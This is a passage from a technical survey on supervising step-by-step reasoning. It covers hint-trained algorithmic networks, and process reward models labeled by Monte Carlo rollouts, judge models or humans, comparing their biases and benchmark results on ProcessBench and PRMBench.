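Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, examined a network trained on insertion-sort hints. In the algorithm, the final predecessor pointers and the answer are identical. They compared the network's pointers at each step with its final answer and found that it had learned the connection between them poorly. They suggest that the network may treat predicting the hints and producing the output as separate tasks. A network trained without hints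 had almost all its final pointers after the first few steps, which suggests that it was sorting in parallel.

They also built a better network without hints. It keeps the loop that feeds predictions into the next step, but learns what to pass through it. It also omits the items' original positions where the answer doesn't depend on them. This network beat the hint-trained baseline on 14 of 18 tasks, but that count is somewhat inflated because the benchmark's four sorting algorithms differ only in their hints and running times. Without hints, they all give the same result, which is counted four times. Counting it once gives 11 of 15.

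Removing hints does not account for the whole gain. In the same comparison, an ordinary network scored 75.3% on insertion sort with hints and 77.3% without them, a difference well within the variation between runs. The redesigned network reached 90.7%.

### Using hints differently

*Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation* (Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues, 2023) defends hints but changes how the network learns from them. Its method, Hint-ReLIC, relies on the fact that an algorithm often takes the same step on different inputs. For example, bubble sort, working from the left, first swaps the 2 and the 1 in both 2, 1, 3 and 2, 1, 5, 3. In 2, 5, 1, 3, it first compares the 2 with the 5.

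Hint-ReLIC replaces the loss for predicting the next hint with one that compares two inputs that share the same next hint. The new loss trains the network to make its representations of that hint similar for both inputs and different from its representations of other possible hints. This teaches the network which parts of the input don't matter at a given step. The table shows test scores in percent for six algorithms. Floyd–Warshall finds the shortest paths between all pairs of nodes, and topological sort orders tasks so that each comes after those it depends on.

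| Algorithm | Predicting hints | No hints | Hint-ReLIC | Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's network without hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heapsort | 32.1 | 68.5 | 95.2 | 90.7 |
| Insertion sort | 75.3 | 77.3 | 92.7 | 90.7 |
| Binary search | 74.6 | 93.2 | 89.7 | 85.3 |
| Topological sort | 87.3 | 84.3 | 96.6 | 94.6 |
| Strongly connected components | 38.5 | 57.6 | 76.8 | 66.4 |
| Floyd–Warshall | 46.5 | 40.8 | 72.2 | 42.2 |

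Hint-ReLIC beat the ordinary network without hints on 15 of 17 algorithms. Bevilacqua and colleagues also added hints that reverse every pointer, but these don't explain most of the improvement. On their own, the reversed pointers raised the score on heapsort from 32.1% to 49.1% and lowered the score on binary search from 74.6% to 50.4%.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova then showed that a similar loss can improve sorting without any hints. They paired lists whose numbers have the same relative order, which any comparison-based sorting algorithm would treat alike. This raised their sorting score to 98.7%, higher than any of Hint-ReLIC's. On Floyd–Warshall, however, Hint-ReLIC scores 30 points higher than their network. Hints can contain useful information, at least for some graph algorithms, but predicting them one after another seems to be a poor way to learn from them.

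### Shortcuts and early stopping

More recent work examines whether networks trained on hints carry out the algorithm at all. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (September 2026), Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained the official CLRS model on lists of 16 numbers. Over 1,000 training steps, the answer loss fell quickly while the hint loss stayed almost flat, and the accuracy of one representative hint remained low.

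They then applied the answer decoder after every step, although the model normally uses it only at the end. The hidden vectors decoded to the sorted order for 32 of the 64 lists by step 4 and for 52 by step 10. Insertion sort itself finished 5 of the lists at step 14 and the other 59 at step 15. It can finish a step early only if the last number is the largest.

For many lists, then, the model reached the answer without following the labeled steps. The test doesn't show what the model did instead. Training was also shorter than the 10,000 steps used in the original CLRS experiments, so the hint loss might have fallen later.

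Mylonas and Spyropoulos also built a network that leaves less room for shortcuts. Each number exchanges messages mainly with its neighbors in the list, and the network receives the result of each comparison as an input. After every step, the network reduces each node's hidden vector to a few bits that describe the node's role, such as "the item on the left of the current comparison", so the hidden vectors can't carry a partly finished answer from one step to the next. After training on lists of 16 numbers, this network sorted every test list of 64 and 128 numbers correctly.

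This success depended on one label, which records whether the current insertion is finished. When Mylonas and Spyropoulos removed it, the network sorted none of the lists, even at length 16. The network still had exact labels for every node's role and every number's position, and enough information to work out whether the insertion was finished, but it did not learn to do so from those labels.

A network can also match every training hint without learning the algorithm. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi studied breadth-first search, which starts at one node and reaches its neighbors, then their neighbors, and so on. The hint is the set of nodes reached so far. In 6 of 23 training runs, the network reproduced every hint on all 6,000 training graphs but failed on graphs that were both deep and dense. After some correct steps, it marked nodes as reached before the search could have reached them.

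In 99% of the training graphs, breadth-first search finishes within five steps. The hints therefore do little to constrain the hidden vectors in later steps, and dense graphs disrupted those vectors through an input that gave each node's number of neighbors, which the search doesn't need. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi eliminated the failures in this network by removing the input, and also by adding 200 dense graphs to the training data. Two of the benchmark's own networks never had the input, yet some of their runs failed in a similar way.

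### Outside the simulated world

Adding dense graphs is easy because the same program can label them, but extending exact labels beyond what the program can generate is much harder. CLEVR's labels are exact because its software placed the objects and "large" means one of two fixed sizes. A photograph of a kitchen comes with no list of its contents and no such definition of "large". FoVer's results on written mathematics show that some of the training carries over to tasks that the tools cannot check. But the problems in FoVer's own dataset are limited to formal logic and grade-school arithmetic, and even some of the arithmetic was translated incorrectly.

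Most real tasks have no program that could record the right steps. Veličković and colleagues left out NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows an efficient exact algorithm, because they could not reliably generate correct outputs for large inputs. Essays, diagnoses and legal arguments have no reference algorithm. Where a reference algorithm exists, it already solves the task, as Mylonas and Spyropoulos acknowledge for insertion sort. Veličković and colleagues hope that networks trained on such algorithms will later help with problems that have no complete record of steps. For most written mathematics, a program can check only the final answer.

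## Labels computed from final answers

A check on the final answer can also supply labels for the steps before it. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced the usual method, in which a language model finishes a partial solution several times. The last step of the partial solution gets a higher label the more often the model reaches the right answer.

Suppose a solution to the book problem begins with 3 × 400 = 1200. To label this step, researchers cut the solution after it and have a model write *K* endings, called rollouts. A program compares each rollout's answer with the answer key. If *K* is 8 and six rollouts end in the correct answer, 60, the soft label for the step is 6/8, or 0.75. The hard label is 1 because at least one rollout succeeded, and it would be 0 if none had. The researchers then cut the solution after its second step and repeat the process.

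For step *t*, the two labels are

$$\hat{y}_t^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_j = a^*] \qquad \hat{y}_t^{\text{hard}} = \max_{j}\, \mathbf{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

where *a*ⱼ is the answer of rollout *j* and *a*\* is the correct answer. The bracket counts as 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't.

Nobody has to read the steps, but the method needs a lot of computation. With eight rollouts per step, a ten-step solution takes 80 rollouts. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) estimate that collecting such labels takes 38.8 times as much computation as training a reward model on final answers.

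### Success and correctness

Both labels depend on the chance that the sampling model reaches the right answer from this point:

$$p_t = P(a = a^* \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_t)$$

The soft label estimates *p*ₜ, and the hard label records whether any of the *K* attempts succeeded. A stronger model would have a different *p*ₜ, but the step 3 × 400 = 1200 is correct whichever model continues from it. The term "process reward model" obscures this difference because, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out, some papers use it for a model that predicts correctness and others for one that predicts success. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, call a model that predicts success a value model.

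A model can fail after a correct step because the rest of the problem is too hard for it. It can also succeed after a wrong step by noticing and repairing the mistake. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows both problems in a reward model trained on hard labels. The reward model gave only 40 points out of 100 to a step that correctly converts 212 in base 3 to 23. It gave 89 points to a step that divides 10101 by 3 and 7 and treats the remaining 481 as prime, although 481 is 13 × 37.

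Hard labels based on eight rollouts can often be wrong. If a step is correct but the model succeeds from it only 5% of the time, all eight rollouts fail with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%, and the step gets the label "wrong". If a step is wrong but the model repairs it 30% of the time, at least one rollout succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%, and the step gets the label "right". Soft labels average 0.05 for the correct step and 0.30 for the wrong one, so the wrong step still scores higher.

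Requiring more successes for a positive label lets fewer wrong steps pass but rejects more correct ones. If a step needed three successes out of eight, the wrong step would pass only 45% of the time, but the correct one would fail more than 99% of the time. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8 and recommend accepting a step after a single success, because their reward models got worse at both choosing solutions and finding errors as the threshold rose. However, *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that steps with very few successes act like mislabeled wrong steps in training. These findings are compatible, since a low success rate can come from a wrong step in an easy problem or a correct step in a hard one.

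### What more rollouts can fix

Let *c*ₜ be 1 if the step is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The error of a soft label then has two parts:

$$\hat{y}_t^{\text{soft}} - c_t = (\hat{y}_t^{\text{soft}} - p_t) + (p_t - c_t)$$

The first bracket is random sampling error. Its typical size is the square root of *p*ₜ(1 − *p*ₜ)/*K*, so it halves when the number of rollouts quadruples. The second bracket is bias, which doesn't depend on *K*, so extra rollouts leave it unchanged.

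Extra rollouts can make hard labels worse. The table continues the example of the correct step with a 5% success rate and the wrong step with a 30% repair rate.

| Rollouts | Correct step gets "wrong" | Wrong step gets "right" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 76% |
| 8 | 66% | 94% |
| 16 | 44% | 99.7% |
| 64 | 4% | over 99.9% |

With unlimited rollouts, every step from which the model has any chance of success would get the label "right".

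Evidence from real labels supports this. In *Math-Shepherd*, hard labels matched human judgments on up to 86% of 160 steps from grade-school problems, but their accuracy fell as the number of rollouts grew. Xie and colleagues used the harder problems of PRM800K and found large disagreements with the human labels at every sampling budget. Larger models hardly helped, as hard labels from general-purpose Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters matched the human labels on 61.0%, 61.0% and 63.1% of steps, respectively.

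Training can account for sampling error without more rollouts. If eight of 16 rollouts succeed, the true chance of success could easily be 0.4 or 0.6, yet ordinary training treats 0.5 as exact. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a reward model to predict a Beta distribution over the possible chances. One output sets the mean and another sets how narrow the distribution is. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that this distribution assigns to the observed count, so it is high when the distribution is narrow and centered far from the observed success rate.

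One method penalizes steps with uncertain scores when choosing among 16 solutions. Across four base models, this raised average accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 points over a reward model trained on the raw fractions. The method's ability to detect wrong steps stayed about the same, which makes sense because its reward model is still trained to predict the chance of success.

### Measuring the errors with SCAN

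To find where the bias occurs, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, compared Monte Carlo labels with the human labels in ProcessBench. They had four models write eight rollouts per step and took the first step with no successful rollout as the predicted first error. They also had each model attempt every question 16 times from the beginning. The share of correct attempts, which they call self-confidence, shows how hard the question is for that model.

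The labels were wrong for 56.2% of solutions with Llama-3.1-8B and 51.8% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Many of these errors, all of which Ding and colleagues call noise, were predictable in direction. On questions where the model's self-confidence was low, the labels tended to place the error too early. Longer solutions have more steps at which a false alarm can occur. If a model had a 30% chance of success from each of ten correct steps, and eight rollouts were run from each, all eight would fail for at least one step in about 45% of solutions.

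Labels that placed the error too late followed a different pattern. With the Qwen model, they were concentrated on questions where the model's self-confidence was high and it can often repair a mistake, while with the Llama model they were spread more evenly. On high-confidence questions, the labels usually placed the error close to its true position, but more often after it than before.

SCAN uses these patterns to decide what to label and how. It runs rollouts only for solutions with wrong answers to questions that the model solves often enough. If a solution to a high-confidence question has the right answer, SCAN counts every step as correct. This takes 6% of the compute that the ordinary method uses.

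In the wrong solutions, steps well before the predicted error get the label 1. The two steps just before it get a soft label divided by the model's self-confidence, with a maximum of 1:

$$\hat{y}_t = \min\left(\frac{\hat{y}_t^{\text{soft}}}{\text{self-confidence}},\ 1\right)$$

For example, suppose the model solves a question 80% of the time, and step 6 is the first step from which no rollouts succeed. If two of eight rollouts from step 5 succeed, step 5 gets a label of 0.25/0.8, or about 0.31, whereas a hard label would be 1. The lower label allows for the possibility that the real error is in step 5 and the model sometimes corrected it.

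The division also corrects for difficulty. A success rate of 0.05 is as good as expected on a question the model solves 5% of the time, but very poor on one it solves 80% of the time. A correct step whose eight rollouts all fail still scores zero after the division, which is a good reason to leave out the hardest questions.

Ding and colleagues report that SCAN lowers the share of wrong labels from 56.2% to 19.1% for Llama and from 51.8% to 29.4% for Qwen. Part of this improvement presumably comes from leaving out hard questions rather than labeling them better.

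SCAN's main result for error detection is its F1 score on ProcessBench. This score combines the share of faulty solutions in which a model finds the first error with the share of sound solutions it accepts, and is low if either share is low. The average F1 rose from 19.9 for the base model, which was prompted to judge solutions before any reward-model training, to 59.1 with SCAN. A fairer comparison used two sets of 100,000 training examples, both also drawing on verdicts from another language model. F1 was 52.5 without SCAN's corrections and 60.8 with them. Accuracy when choosing the best of eight solutions rose from 69.0% to 70.3%.

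The SCAN reward model with an F1 of 59.1 also did slightly better than one trained on the human labels in PRM800K, which scored 56.5. But its advantage came from the easier problems. On Omni-MATH, the hardest collection, the two were level, and the SCAN model wrongly reported an error in 47% of sound solutions, compared with 14% for the model trained on human labels. We would expect such false alarms if correct steps in hard problems still got low labels.

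SCAN also can't detect faulty reasoning in a solution it has accepted because the answer is right, a limitation Ding and colleagues acknowledge. As the ProcessBench labels showed, this risk is small on easy questions but much larger on hard ones.

### Discounting repaired mistakes

Xie and colleagues focus on the rollouts that make wrong steps look right. For each rollout that reaches the right final answer, they ask a second language model whether a later step explicitly corrects the step they are labeling. If so, they count the rollout as a failure for that step. They then compute the hard label as before.

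In the 481 example, a rollout might continue with the false claim, then notice that 481 is 13 × 37 and finish correctly. The ordinary method would count that rollout as evidence that the claim was right, whereas Xie and colleagues' method counts it as a failure.

The check has to catch nearly every repair, because one missed rollout is enough for a positive hard label. Suppose it catches 80% of the repairs in the earlier example. The apparent success rate of the wrong step drops from 30% to 6%, but there is still a 39% chance that at least one of eight rollouts counts as a success. The check may also miss a rollout that uses the right value without mentioning the mistake.

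On the PRM800K test set, the labels improved modestly. Agreement with human labels rose from 66.5% to 69.3% with rollouts from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the model used for the training data. The largest gain, from 61.0% to 71.0%, came with a different rollout model and a larger checking model.

Xie and colleagues then train a reward model on the filtered labels and have it score every step. If its score differs from the label by more than a set threshold, the score replaces the label. They retrain on the revised labels and repeat the process with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The idea is that the scores of a model trained on mostly good labels will differ most from the bad ones.

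The table compares reward models trained on the same 128,000 solutions. The last column shows accuracy when each reward model chose the best of eight solutions by Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

| Labels | Average F1 on ProcessBench | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hard labels | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| Repaired rollouts counted as failures | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| The same, with repeated revision | 57.4 | 75.9% |

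The reward model improved far more at finding errors than at choosing answers. The best version only matched a majority vote among the eight solutions, which was right 75.8% of the time. With the ordinary labels, the chosen solution was right less often than a single answer from the same solver, at 72.7%.

The revision was also meant to correct labels that were too low, but results on hard problems suggest it was less effective at this. On OlympiadBench, the share of faulty solutions in which the reward model found the first error rose from 12.6% to 35.8% over the two stages, while the share of sound solutions it accepted rose only from 60.1% to 60.5%. This may be a weakness of letting a model revise its own training labels. If it has learned from biased labels that difficult steps are usually wrong, its scores will agree with those labels and the revision won't correct them.

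### Labels without rollouts

If a problem comes with a worked solution, a program can search that solution for each intermediate result of the solution being labeled. If the worked solution starts with 3 × 400, the program would find 1200 but miss the 20 days per book from an equally valid solution that starts with 400 / 20. *Math-Shepherd* compared this method with rollout labels and found that rollout labels agreed better with human judgments. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a more recent method, SPARE, that uses a reference solution to guide step labeling.

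*AutoPSV* (Lu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) uses final answers to train a verifier that predicts whether a solution will end correctly, then labels each step using the verifier's confidence after that step. This avoids rollouts, but the verifier still estimates the chance of success.

Yuan and colleagues get step rewards directly from a model trained on whole solutions. They start with two copies of a language model and keep one fixed as a reference. They train the other so that correct solutions become more probable under it than under the reference, and incorrect ones less probable. The reward for a step is

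$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_t \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_t \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})}$$

where π_θ is the trained model, π_ref the reference and β a scaling constant. With β at 0.05, a step that has become twice as probable gets a reward of about 0.035, and one that has become half as probable gets −0.035. The step rewards add up to the reward for the whole solution, so training on whole solutions also determines the rewards for steps.

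Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total after step *t* is a kind of average over all the ways the reference model could finish the solution:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r(y)/\beta} \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_t\right]$$

Here *r*(*y*) is the reward for a finished solution *y*. When β is very large, this is the ordinary average, like a soft label. When β is close to zero, it approaches the reward of the best possible ending, like a hard label. Yuan and colleagues argue that soft labels are too low on hard problems and hard labels too high, so a value in between may be more accurate. But the equation holds for whatever rewards the model has learned, so it doesn't show that those rewards are accurate.

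Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, compute this kind of average from 16 rollouts per step. They used the resulting reward model to pick the best of 16 solutions to each training problem, then trained solvers on the selected solutions. One solver's accuracy on MATH rose from 28.6% to 32.8%, compared with 32.0% when the reward model had learned from hard labels and 30.1% with soft ones. A second solver improved from 42.8% to 44.2%, compared with 43.6% for hard labels and 43.2% for soft ones. The compromise seems to help a little, but it can't put the two steps in the earlier example in the right order, because a 30% success rate gives a higher value than a 5% rate at any setting between the soft and hard labels.

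In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the implicit rewards picked correct solutions more often than their version of *Math-Shepherd* did, with less than 1/38 of its training data. Adding *Math-Shepherd*'s step labels brought no improvement. But these tests checked only final answers. Zhang and colleagues at Qwen used ProcessBench to test two reward models based on this method, and the average F1 was only about 31. Both models flagged errors in more than half of the sound solutions to grade-school problems.

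### When success is the better target

Some researchers want the step reward to depend on the chance of success. A solver can build a solution by writing several candidates for the next step, keeping the most promising one and continuing from there. Suppose two first steps are both correct, but the solver reaches the correct answer 90% of the time from one and 20% of the time from the other. The solver should choose the first, but both steps would get the same label for correctness.

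Labels computed from final answers can work well. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) trained a model on final answers and used it to guide search. On GSM8K, the share of solutions with right answers rose from under 35% to over 65%. In the Game of 24, where the solver must combine four numbers to make 24, it rose from about 10% to 80%.

The argument is even stronger for agents, which search for information or use software over many steps. A search query is neither true nor false, so correctness may not be a useful standard for it. *KARL* (2026) generates several candidates at each step, including search queries and summaries, and keeps the one with the highest predicted chance of success. *AgentPRM* (2025) argues that a step's reward should reflect both the chance of success and the step's progress toward the goal.

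*Rewarding Progress* (2024) rewards each step by how much it changes the solver's chance of success. If the chance is 60% both before and after the solver correctly restates the question, the restatement gets no reward. A mistake that lowers the chance from 90% to 70% gets −0.2, even though 70% would be a high soft label. Measuring the change removes some of the bias from problem difficulty, but a mistake that the solver can always repair still gets no penalty.

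The paper also argues that the chances should come from a model other than the solver, called a prover. The prover can be weaker than the solver and still improve it. Search with these rewards was more than 8% more accurate than search with outcome reward models, and used computation 1.5 to 5 times as efficiently.

Labels for success also require a different way of scoring whole solutions. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores, which makes sense if each score is the probability that one step is correct. But a predicted chance of success already reflects all the earlier steps. If the predictions are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, their product is 0.27, although the solution now has a predicted 90% chance of ending correctly. Zhang and colleagues at Qwen found that the last step's score alone worked better for reward models trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product or minimum of the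 step scores worked better for those trained on judgments of whether each step is correct.

In their first experiments, hard Monte Carlo labels also worked about as well as PRM800K for choosing answers, but much worse for finding errors. A reward model trained on the Monte Carlo labels picked a right answer from eight solutions 65.5% of the time, compared with 64.9% for one trained on PRM800K, and neither beat a majority vote, at 66.2%. For finding errors, the Monte Carlo model's F1 was 40.2, compared with 56.5 for the PRM800K model.

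The chance of success is a sensible target if the same solver will continue from the step and only the answer matters, but a poor one if people want to rely on the reasoning. A search can keep the false claim that 481 is prime and still reach the correct answer if the solver usually corrects the mistake later. But if the same scores are used as rewards in training, the solver gets credit for making the false claim.

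## Labels written by other models

Rollouts measure how often a solver recovers from the false claim that 481 is prime. A language model can instead check the claim directly by trying small divisors until it finds that 481 = 13 × 37. A model used this way is called a judge model, and its verdicts can replace human annotators' labels.

A model can also write the steps themselves for another model to imitate. A wrong line in one of these traces trains the student to write that line, whereas a wrong verdict on a step gives a reward model one bad label.

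### Traces from a teacher or from the model itself

GSM8K-Aug, a common training set in work on hidden steps, consists of about 385,000 examples that researchers generated with GPT-4 in the style of GSM8K. The steps are mostly bare equations. A calculator can confirm that 3 × 400 is 1200, but not that the problem calls for multiplying 3 by 400. Checking the final answers against a key helps little, because GPT-4 also wrote the new problems and their answers.

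In STaR, a method Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022, the model writes its own training steps. It starts with a few worked examples and attempts every problem in a training set. A program keeps the solutions that end in the right answer, and the researchers train the model on them, then repeat the cycle with the improved model.

Problems the model never solves add nothing to the training data, so the data lean toward easy problems. A variant called rationalization addresses this by showing the model the correct answer and asking for steps that lead to it. The researchers then remove the answer from the prompt and train on the steps as if the model had found them unaided.

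Both versions check only the final answer, so the model can end up training on 3 × 20 = 60 for the book problem. Rationalization may make this worse, since a model given the answer 60 can choose any numbers that produce it. The filter probably lets little bad reasoning through on grade-school problems, but much more on olympiad problems, where right answers often come with faulty steps.

### A large reward model as the annotator

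Lightman and colleagues needed far more step labels for their small-scale experiments than they could buy, so they generated the labels with the large reward model they had trained on PRM800K. The smaller models were pretrained with about 200 times less compute than the large one. A small generator wrote up to 200 solutions per problem, and the large reward model labeled each solution up to the first step it judged incorrect.

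The large model gives each step a probability of being negative. The researchers counted a step as incorrect when this probability exceeded 20%, rather than 50%, because they had noticed that the model slightly favored positive verdicts. A step with a 30% chance of being negative was therefore labeled incorrect, even though the model's output made it more likely to be acceptable. They describe the exact cutoff as arbitrary.

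A lower threshold catches errors when the labeling model's rating is uncertain, but not when it rates a wrong step as very likely correct. In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The solution counts five ways to exchange balls of the same color out of 30 possible outcomes, which gives a probability of 1/6. But once Alice's ball is in his bag, Bob has two balls of that color to choose from, so there are ten ways and the probability is 1/3. The large reward model rated the step as correct, and a small model trained on such labels would learn to do the same.

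The experiments tested how well the small reward models chose solutions with correct answers, but not how often the large model's step labels matched human labels.

### Monte Carlo, judge and human labels compared

In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues at Qwen compared reward models trained on all three kinds of label. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judge every step of 860,000 solutions, and also labeled the same solutions by sampling eight rollouts per step. The human labels came from PRM800K, and a fourth dataset came from *Math-Shepherd*. All the reward models started from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

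The table gives the share of problems answered correctly when each reward model chose the best of eight solutions, and the average F1 for finding the first error on ProcessBench. The last two columns show the two components of F1 on Omni-MATH, the hardest collection.

| Labels | Training examples | Best of eight | Average F1 | Errors located, Omni-MATH | Sound solutions accepted, Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
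| Monte Carlo, *Math-Shepherd* | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 | 4.0% | 95.0% |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 | 12.1% | 54.4% |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 | 22.3% | 95.4% |
| Human | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 | 29.8% | 86.3% |

The two middle rows give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in their labels. The judge's labels were better overall, but on GSM8K the Monte Carlo labels gave a higher F1, 74.0 compared with 60.9. On Omni-MATH, the judge's labels gave 36.1 and the Monte Carlo labels 19.8, which fits the known weakness of rollouts on hard problems.

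Human labels gave the best results with the fewest examples, and they generalized to olympiad problems even though they all came from MATH. But the solutions in PRM800K, the human-labeled dataset, also differ from those the judge labeled, and many were chosen because they looked convincing. That choice may explain some of PRM800K's ten-point lead over the judge's labels.

The model trained on the judge's verdicts was very lenient, accepting 94.8% to 99.0% of sound solutions in the four collections but locating only 22.3% to 44.0% of the errors. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was less lenient. When Zhang and colleagues prompted it to find the errors in ProcessBench directly, it located 36.6% of those on Omni-MATH and had an average F1 of 61.2. The trained model was a tenth of the size, so its worse results don't come from the labels alone.

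### Why best-of-eight tests missed the difference

The four datasets look almost equal on best-of-eight accuracy alone, and human labels rank second to last. All four also scored slightly below a majority vote.

A best-of-eight test checks only the final answer of the solution that the reward model rates highest. A model that picks the faulty solution 3 × 20 = 60 therefore gets full credit, because the answer is correct. A stricter model that rejects this solution scores no higher, and it scores lower if it picks one with a wrong answer instead. ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with correct answers but faulty steps. Averaged over the four collections, the reward model trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels located the error in 3.8% of these solutions and the one trained on human labels in 38.2%, although their best-of-eight scores differed by only 0.6 points.

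Some reward models also seem to have ended up grading answers. Four publicly released models gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. Because a low score on any step lowers the score of the whole solution, the score for the answer often decided the ranking.

In *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) found the same mismatch with a different test of step verdicts. Across seven reward models, scores on that test and best-of-eight accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.05. Seven models are too few for a precise estimate, but best-of-eight accuracy did not predict which models were good at finding errors.

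### Keeping labels on which two sources agree

Zhang and colleagues then combined the judge with the rollouts, keeping a solution only if both methods placed the first error at the same step or both found no error. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions remained. A reward model trained on these was much better at finding errors than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as good as one trained on all the judge's labels.

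The filter helps because the two methods tend to fail for different reasons. Rollouts reject a correct step when the rest of the problem is too hard for the solver, but a judge can still accept the step if it only has to check that step. A judge may miss an arithmetic slip that keeps the rollouts from reaching the correct answer.

Results improved further with more data. The researchers started with 3 million solutions, kept 1.5 million, and trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on them. Its average F1 was 73.5, compared with 61.2 for the much larger judge, so a model can outperform its labeler when a second source removes some of the labeler's mistakes. It also chose the right answer from eight solutions 67.6% of the time, more often than majority voting did.

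But both methods can miss an error in a solution whose final answer is right. If the rollouts succeed despite the error and a lenient judge overlooks it, the filter keeps the solution as a fully correct example. The final 7B model still failed to locate the error in 46% of ProcessBench's solutions that had correct answers but faulty steps. The filter probably also discards many hard solutions, for which good labels would be most useful.

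In *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025) added error types to existing labels and used a similar filter. They took the steps that PRM800K's annotators had marked negative and had a 32-billion-parameter model classify each one as a mathematical error, an inconsistency or both. If the model detected no error in a step, they dropped the example. They filtered a smaller set of Monte Carlo labels in the same way.

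Their reward model predicts the kinds of error before it scores the step. Trained on the PRM800K part alone, it reached an average F1 of 65.2 on ProcessBench, 6.7 points above the best previous model trained only on that dataset. However, when a person marks an error that the model misses, the person is often right, so the examples dropped by the filter probably include errors that the model is bad at recognizing. Those examples would have been valuable for training.

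### Leniency and style

PRMBench tests step verdicts on specific kinds of error. Song and colleagues took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite them to include a contradiction, a missing condition, a redundant step or another planned fault. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the problems and judged the changes correct and reasonable in over 92% of them, so a few percent of the labels may be wrong.

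People scored 83.8 on a scale where random guessing gives 50. The best models, o1-mini and an experimental Gemini 2.0 model, both scored 68.8, although o1-mini took only a sample of 394 problems. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the size of the gap is out of date. The breakdown is more informative:

| Model | Correct steps accepted | Faulty steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, as a judge | 82.9% | 58.2% |
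| Gemini 2.0 thinking model, as a judge | 89.0% | 49.8% |
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B, a reward model | 95.0% | 13.0% |
| Skywork-7B, a reward model | 30.1% | 79.7% |

Most of the models are lenient, but Skywork-7B has the opposite bias. Part of the apparent leniency comes from PRMBench's definition of an error, which includes redundant steps even if they are true. The 72-billion-parameter reward model from Zhang and colleagues scored only 50.4 on redundancy, but its training labels recorded whether steps were correct, so it was not trained to reject true steps that add nothing.

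The wording of a step can also affect the verdict. Judges that compare whole chatbot answers tend to favor longer ones, and judges of single steps might similarly favor fluent or confident wording. On PRMBench, GPT-4o scored 72.0 on ordinary factual errors, 71.1 on errors stated with great confidence and 65.7 on statements altered subtly enough to look correct. A confident tone seems to have made little difference and a plausible appearance more, but the categories contain different errors. A proper test would give the judge the same step in several wordings.

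The judge's instructions can matter even more than the wording of the step. In *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (2026), Zhao, Yan and colleagues asked 11 models to check reasoning about sound recordings, for example about which instrument is playing or who speaks first. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the score of one small model, Gemma-4-E4B, from 38.1 to 50.5, but lowered that of another, Qwen2-Audio-7B, from 43.5 to 34.5, below the 37.2 that random verdicts would score. Anyone who uses a judge to label training data therefore needs to test the exact prompt as well as the model.

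### When labeler and learner share a blind spot

A judge is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the model it is judging. If both treat 481 as prime, the judge will approve the model's false claim, and more verdicts from the same judge won't help.

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had a model write 12 solutions to each problem and then score them itself. On 674 olympiad problems, the solution with the highest score was right 62.2% of the time, compared with 65.4% for a majority vote among the same 12 answers.

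Zhao and colleagues found that four of the models they tested, including the two strongest open-weight models, judged their own traces less accurately than those of other models. They attribute this to weaknesses that affect both how a model writes traces and how it checks them. Another explanation is that stronger models make subtler mistakes, which would be hard for any judge to catch. Comparing several judges on the same traces could help distinguish these explanations. Two weaker models judged their own traces more accurately than those of other models, so familiarity with a model's style may sometimes help.

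Labeling errors can compound when a model is trained on its own labels, or on those of a model trained on them. In the Qwen comparison, the judge located 36.6% of the errors on Omni-MATH and its student 22.3%. If the student labeled data for a third model and the same proportion were lost again, the third would locate about 14%. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, and a larger student might lose less. But further rounds would not recover the missed errors, because each model would be trained on them only as correct steps.

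A test that uses the same judge would not reveal the problem either. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls it circular to use one family of judges for both the training reward and the final evaluation. If the judge wrongly accepts a kind of step, the trained model learns to write such steps and the evaluation counts them as correct.

### Several judges

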